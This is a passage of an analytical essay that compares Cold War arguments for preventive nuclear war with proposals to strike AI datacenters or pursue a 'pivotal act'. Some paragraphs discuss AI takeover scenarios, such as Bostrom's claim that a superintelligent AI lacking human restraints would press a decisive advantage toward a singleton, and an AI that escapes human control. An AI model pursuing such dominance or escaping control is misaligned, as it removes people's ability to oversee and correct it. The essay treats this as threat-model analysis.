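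A missile strike on a datacenter would likely have a death toll closer to that of the Osirak raid than to that of either war. If the norm is mainly revulsion at killing large numbers of innocent people, it will restrain a government that expects a nuclear war to follow, but do little to restrain one that expects to destroy a building at night. It will do even less to prevent covert sabotage, the first resort under MAIM, because the public may never learn who was responsible.

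### Democratic politics

Schweller (1992) claimed in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* that no democracy has ever started a preventive war. He argued that a democracy whose power is declining instead makes concessions, finds allies or builds up its own strength. Voters dislike fighting a war now to avoid one that may never come, and a leader who fights can never prove that the later war would have happened. George Kennan argued that a preventive war needs secrecy and speed, and that the American constitutional system divides the decision among too many people to allow either.

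Levy, in *Preventive War*, replied that "never" is too strong, though he finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained than other states. Elected leaders have to answer for a war they fight, but they can leave the consequences of waiting to a successor. But Levy also notes that people tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so leaders who see their country declining may gamble on war.

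Schweller expects democracies to hold back from preventive war against strong opponents, though not weak ones, and he counts a conflict as a war only if it causes at least a thousand battle deaths. Israel is a democracy, but its raid on Osirak is not a counterexample because it killed eleven people. For the same reason, his finding has almost no bearing on an airstrike on a datacenter unless the strike grows into a war.

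Opinion polls show that most Americans accepted the advocates' forecast of war with the Soviet Union but rejected their conclusion that the United States should attack first. In October 1954, 64 per cent expected a major war sooner or later, and only 23 per cent thought the two sides could go on living more or less peacefully. That same year, about three-quarters opposed attacking while America was still ahead. In October 1953, 79 per cent wanted Eisenhower to meet the Soviet leader. Silverstone points out that the pollsters did not ask people for their reasons, so the answers could reflect conscience, fear or hope.

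If opinion about AI works the same way, convincing people that superintelligence is dangerous will not by itself convince them to support airstrikes, but a disaster might. Bernard Brodie, whom Levy quotes, thought Americans would back really bold action only out of great anger or great fright, and they felt both after the attacks of September 2001, before the war in Iraq. A lethal AI accident could have a similar effect, and people might then want to attack a country that had nothing to do with it.

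The constitutional restraint also looks weaker than it did. A long public debate preceded the invasion of Iraq. *A False Choice* (2026), an American Spectator opinion piece, quotes a *New York Times* report that called the February 2026 attack on Iran "the ultimate war of choice" and criticized President Trump for not having spent months making a case for it. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, and a company planning a pivotal act would not face voters or a legislature.

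### Too few bombs and an exposed Western Europe

The military explanation is that the United States could not have won a preventive war without heavy losses, and that no further explanation is needed. In April 1947 David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Truman that not one atomic bomb was ready for immediate use. During the Berlin blockade a year later, James Forrestal and General Vandenberg recommended that Truman consider carrying out the war plan Broiler, with about a hundred bombs. The country had about half that many and, by Silverstone's figures, only 32 bombers to carry them. Whatever the bombers did, the Soviet army could still have marched into Western Europe. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian who has closely studied the strategic side of these years, gives weight to both practical reasons like these and moral ones.

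The shortage of bombs explains why Truman could not have attacked in 1947, but not why he never ordered a crash programme to build a force that could. A president who wanted a preventive war would have started by making more bombs. Truman instead spent much of the American nuclear monopoly trying to put the bomb under international control.

Complacency may partly explain why the United States did not adopt preventive war. Truman believed that the country would stay well ahead for years, and people who expect to keep their lead have no reason to rush into war, whatever their morals. American officials also tried to buy up the world's known uranium, and the Office of Net Assessment study suggests that they hoped a shortage would hold back the Soviet program. The Soviets found uranium at home and in Czechoslovakia.

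The shortage of American bombs also ended too early to be the whole explanation. In 1950, NSC-68 estimated that the Soviets had between ten and twenty bombs. By 1951 the United States had more than four hundred, and Truman still refused to start a preventive war. The danger to Western Europe lasted longer, so it is the stronger of the two military explanations.

The shortage hardly applies to AI, because the largest datacenters are few, their locations are known, and conventional missiles or drones can damage them. The danger of retaliation is greater than it was in the 1940s, at least between the great powers. Truman could have attacked the Soviet Union before 1949 without risking an atomic bomb on an American city, but no country can now attack China or Russia without risking nuclear retaliation. Taiwan is perhaps the closest parallel to Western Europe, since it is valuable and lies close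 to one rival's army and far from the other's. If the military explanation is right, nuclear powers will leave each other's datacenters alone, but countries without nuclear weapons or powerful allies will have no such protection, just as Iraq and Syria had none.

### An alternative that governments could live with

Levy writes that a declining state has less reason to attack if it can protect itself by other means, such as allies, weapons or a stronger economy. The United States had all of these, as well as Kennan's policy of containment. Even NSC-68, which took a more alarmed view of the Soviet threat, recommended rearmament rather than war.

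American decisions give this explanation some support. Eisenhower, who had no instinctive moral objection to preventive war, decided against attacking the Soviet Union. Lyndon Johnson decided against attacking China in 1964, although China did not yet have a bomb and could not have reached the United States with one. In both cases officials had come to think that they could live with a nuclear-armed enemy. George W. Bush, who did not think the United States could live with a nuclear-armed Iraq, invaded the country in 2003.

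These are only three decisions, and the likely losses from attacking differed too. But an alternative to war existed in 2003 as well. In *Striking First*, published that spring, Betts (2003) argued that deterrence had worked on Saddam Hussein whenever Washington had tried it. Saddam had held back his chemical and biological weapons in 1991 after an American warning, and had not attacked a neighbour since. Restraint evidently depends on whether a government's leaders believe in an alternative, not on whether one exists.

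Levy argues that alternatives to preventive war are less attractive when power shifts quickly, because there is no time to find allies or build weapons, and when the shift is permanent, because there is no reason to wait. In the mid-1930s British leaders expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, which was a main reason they chose appeasement. Alternatives to force would be least attractive if a lead in AI were both sudden and lasting.

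Kennan's containment policy also relied on Soviet leaders who wanted to survive and could recognise a superior force. An AI that had escaped human control might not care about surviving, or might face no superior force. Until such an AI is built, however, the parties to be restrained are governments and companies, which do want to survive and which respond to threats, bribes, lawsuits and embarrassment. The reasoning behind containment therefore applies reasonably well before superintelligence exists, but badly afterwards. Many advocates of a moratorium would agree, and would say this is why restraint has to come before superintelligence.

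### Bostrom's version of the question

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the parallel in *Superintelligence* (2014). He treats the atomic monopoly as close to a decisive strategic advantage, and asks why the United States did not use it to create a "singleton", his word for a world with a single decision-maker at the top. He says it might have tried to do so by building a large arsenal and threatening, or carrying out, a first strike against any country that started an atomic programme, an approach he associates with Russell and von Neumann. A gentler option was to trade the monopoly for a strong international authority, as in the Baruch Plan.

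Bostrom then lists what can stop a human organisation from exploiting such an advantage. Its leaders may be averse to risk, or satisfied with less than everything. They may follow rules instead of maximising anything. They may also be confused about their position, unable to agree among themselves, or unwilling to accept the losses a takeover would bring. Nearly all of these restraints appear in the American record. He argues that a superintelligent AI might have none of these restraints, and would be more likely to press its advantage.

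This changes what we can learn about a pivotal act from the refusal of preventive war. Truman was held back by his own scruples, worried allies, a divided government, and generals who disagreed about numbers. Few of those restraints would still work once a company's AI was carrying out its plan. An advocate who thinks hesitation would be fatal may see that as an advantage, but it is a strong reason to oppose the plan for anyone who doubts that the AI is aligned.

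### What decades without nuclear war show

Advocates of preventive war made a forecast that later events tested. Suppose that in 1950 someone thought it equally likely that the chance of a nuclear war in the coming decades was 90 per cent or 20 per cent. The chance of avoiding one was then 10 per cent on the first view and 80 per cent on the second. Since no nuclear war occurred, the odds between the two views are now one to eight, and the first has a probability of 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

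This counts heavily against the view that war was nearly certain, but less against moderate pessimism. Russell's odds of six to four, or a 60 per cent chance of war, would still have a one-third probability of being right when compared with the same rival estimate.

In the same example, someone who gave the two views even odds in 1950 would have put the overall chance of war at 55 per cent. That is above the 40 per cent threshold for a strike in the first worked example of the closing-window formula, so a careful person with these made-up numbers would have favoured war. After decades of peace, the same person would put the chance of war over a similar period at about 28 per cent and would oppose a strike. The same reasoning gives a different answer because of the evidence from those decades, which was available only because nobody had struck.

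The absence of nuclear war so far is weaker evidence against a small yearly risk than against a large one. The table gives the chance of getting through the 77 years since the first Soviet test without a nuclear war, if the risk had been the same every year.

| Risk of nuclear war in each year | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 68% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |

The decades without nuclear war are strong evidence against an annual risk of 5 per cent, but little evidence against a risk of 1 per cent, which would still mean a 63 per cent chance of war in the next century. The bombs that Russell wanted to prevent still exist, and the war he predicted could still happen.

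It is also hard to establish from the historical record why preventive war was not adopted. Gavin's *How Dangerous?* (2020) points out that historians with millions of pages of documents still disagree about what caused the First World War, and that explaining a war that never happened is harder. Most strategists credit deterrence. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* notes that deterrence does not explain well why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, or why several non-nuclear states have attacked nuclear-armed ones, as Argentina did in its 1982 war with Britain. She proposes a different explanation, a taboo against using nuclear weapons at all.

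For AI, the reason peace held matters more than the fact that it did. If deterrence kept the peace, the question is whether something similar could work on AI projects. If a taboo did, someone would have to create one against building superintelligence before a disaster like Hiroshima had shown people why it was needed. If peace was a matter of luck, the nuclear case offers no method to copy.

### Near misses

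There is some documentary evidence that luck helped prevent nuclear war. In *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, Gavin calls it frightening to read what both sides wrote during the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983. Other scholars have catalogued accidents and mistakes in handling nuclear weapons. Gavin also thinks that these weapons caused the most dangerous crises of the Cold War. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, began because the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

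Near misses should push the estimate back towards the pessimists. If a record of near misses like this one was three times as likely on the 90 per cent view as on the 20 per cent view, the odds on the pessimistic view rise from 1:8 to 3:8, and its probability from 11 to about 27 per cent. The factor of three is invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the real one.

Near misses are also ambiguous evidence. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to war and chose to back away, which is roughly what believers in deterrence would have predicted. A false alarm or a mishandled bomb is better evidence for luck, because it can lead to disaster without any leader choosing one. A crisis that ended in compromise partly supports both sides of the argument, and people tend to count it for their own.

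### Can survivors learn from surviving?

A stranger objection is that people can only look back on a peaceful past if they are alive to do so. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this biases estimates of catastrophic risk. ("Anthropic" here refers to the existence of the observer, not to the AI company.) They had in mind mainly natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability P of happening, and leaves anyone to study it with a probability Q. Survivors will then find it in their past with a probability of only

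PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50 per cent and Q is 10 per cent, this comes to about 9 per cent. Survivors who took their own history as a fair sample would estimate the risk at less than a fifth of its true value. If Q is zero, no survivor will find such a catastrophe in their history, however likely it was.

By this argument, a living person should take their own survival for granted on either of the two views of 1950, and ask only how surprising peace is to someone who survived. The answer depends on how many people the war would have killed.

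| Share of people the war would have removed | Probability left for the 90% view |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 35% |
| Everyone | 50% |

In the last row survivors learn nothing, because they would see peace whichever view was true.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument. He denies that our inability to observe our own extinction creates a bias like survivorship bias, in which a researcher studies only the companies that did not fail. The example shows one reason to agree with him. A person is more likely to be alive if the risk was low, so being alive is itself evidence of low risk. The probability of being alive and seeing no war is 10 per cent on the first view and 80 per cent on the second, whatever share of people the war would have killed. Counting both facts therefore brings every row of the table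 back to 11 per cent.

Even if Ćirković and his colleagues are right, the anthropic shadow is small here, because a nuclear war in the 1950s would have left many survivors to observe it. Planners expected Broiler to cause about seven million Soviet casualties, in a world of roughly 2.5 billion people. A war with hydrogen bombs later in the decade would have been far worse, but much of Africa, Latin America and southern Asia would have been outside the target lists. People born since then might assign a higher chance that a war would have prevented them from existing, because their parents or grandparents could have died. Even if that chance were 50 per cent, the probability of the pessimistic view would rise only from 11 to 17 per cent.

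Human extinction by AI belongs in the last row, where the disagreement between Thomas and the others matters most, but so far that disagreement makes little practical difference. The absence of an AI catastrophe to date is weak evidence anyway, because nobody has yet built the kind of AI that the pessimists fear.

### The case that critics draw from the record

Betts looked for a past preventive war that was worth fighting and could not find one. His best candidate was a war that France never fought. It might have stopped Hitler in 1936, when German troops entered the Rhineland, a German region that the Treaty of Versailles had closed to them. Even then, he thought, Germany's strength and grievances would have remained. He added that nobody in 1936 considered another world war inevitable.

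The comparison with the Cold War is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on expert alarm. Able people were sure that war with Stalin, and later with Mao, was coming, and they were wrong. Yet hardly anyone was sure of war when a preventive war might have done some good. Confidence does not seem to have tracked danger at all, though two or three cases are too few to measure this properly.

Betts also argues that whoever wants to strike first bears the burden of proof, because the harm from striking is certain and the enemy's future attack is not. The threat may pass without a war. Stalin died within a few years of the calls to attack him, and in the early 1970s Richard Nixon's diplomacy turned Mao from a dire threat into a tacit ally. Striking can also produce the enemy that the attacker feared. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019),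 Silverstone calls this the preventive war paradox. He says that in the vast majority of cases the attacker has brought on the greater danger by creating hostility and a desire for revenge.

The critics' best point about AI is that people who are sure superintelligence means extinction may be overlooking something simple, as Russell and von Neumann did. Both were among the cleverest people alive, and they understood the bomb, but they did not foresee that two hostile governments, each able to destroy the other, might quarrel for forty years without doing so. Deterrence needed no scientific discovery, and Brodie had already described its purpose in 1946, when he wrote that the main job of armed forces would now be to avert wars.

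They may also be overlooking something that makes matters worse. The possibility that unknown considerations make the danger greater or smaller than forecast is a reason to trust the forecast less and to prefer actions that governments can undo.

### The case that defenders draw

Defenders of the AI proposals can accept nearly all of this history and still deny that it applies to AI. Nuclear deterrence worked, if it did, because governments could usually tell who had attacked them, had cities to lose, and could hide enough weapons to hit back. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world in which they could not hide enough weapons, so a first strike could safely disarm the enemy. Leaders no worse than Kennedy and Khrushchev might then have felt compelled to attack. The physics of nuclear weapons was not guaranteed to allow deterrence, and the same is true of AI. If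 a superintelligence is misaligned, there may be nobody to deter and no way to strike back.

Advocates of force can also say that a good outcome does not prove a good decision. A man who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still taken a stupid risk. The Office of Net Assessment study makes the case for war in 1947 or 1948 about as strongly as anyone has. It argues that a number of Soviet cities would have been destroyed as Hiroshima was, which it calls horrible, but that the war would have done far less damage than a third world war with hydrogen bombs. In its view, the war would also have been the first and most important act of non-proliferation, and without it the world got several nuclear powers and a permanent possibility of disaster.

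That case assumes that the war would have settled the matter. Quester takes the case seriously, but Blackwell reports that Quester thought a preventive war would have been "much less than the once-and-for-all solution". The Americans would have had to indefinitely police every country that had physicists.

It is right to judge a decision by what a reasonable person could have known at the time rather than by its outcome, but Russell still falls short by that standard because he never answered Kennan's case for patience. The same standard applies to people who now want to use force against AI projects. They have to answer the best arguments that alignment is easier, progress slower, or ordinary politics more effective than they think. Yudkowsky and his colleagues have at least tried to, at great length, and a critic who only points out that Russell was wrong about Stalin has not answered their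 arguments.

Defenders can also apply Betts's burden of proof to AI companies. He places it on whoever takes a harmful step that might be unnecessary, which in 1950 was the attacker. Supporters of a moratorium think it now falls on any company that trains a superintelligence, since the company would be risking everyone's life on its own opinion that the system is safe. Their argument is strong as long as they are asking only for a halt. Once they ask for an airstrike on a nuclear power, they are proposing such a step themselves, and the burden falls on them too.
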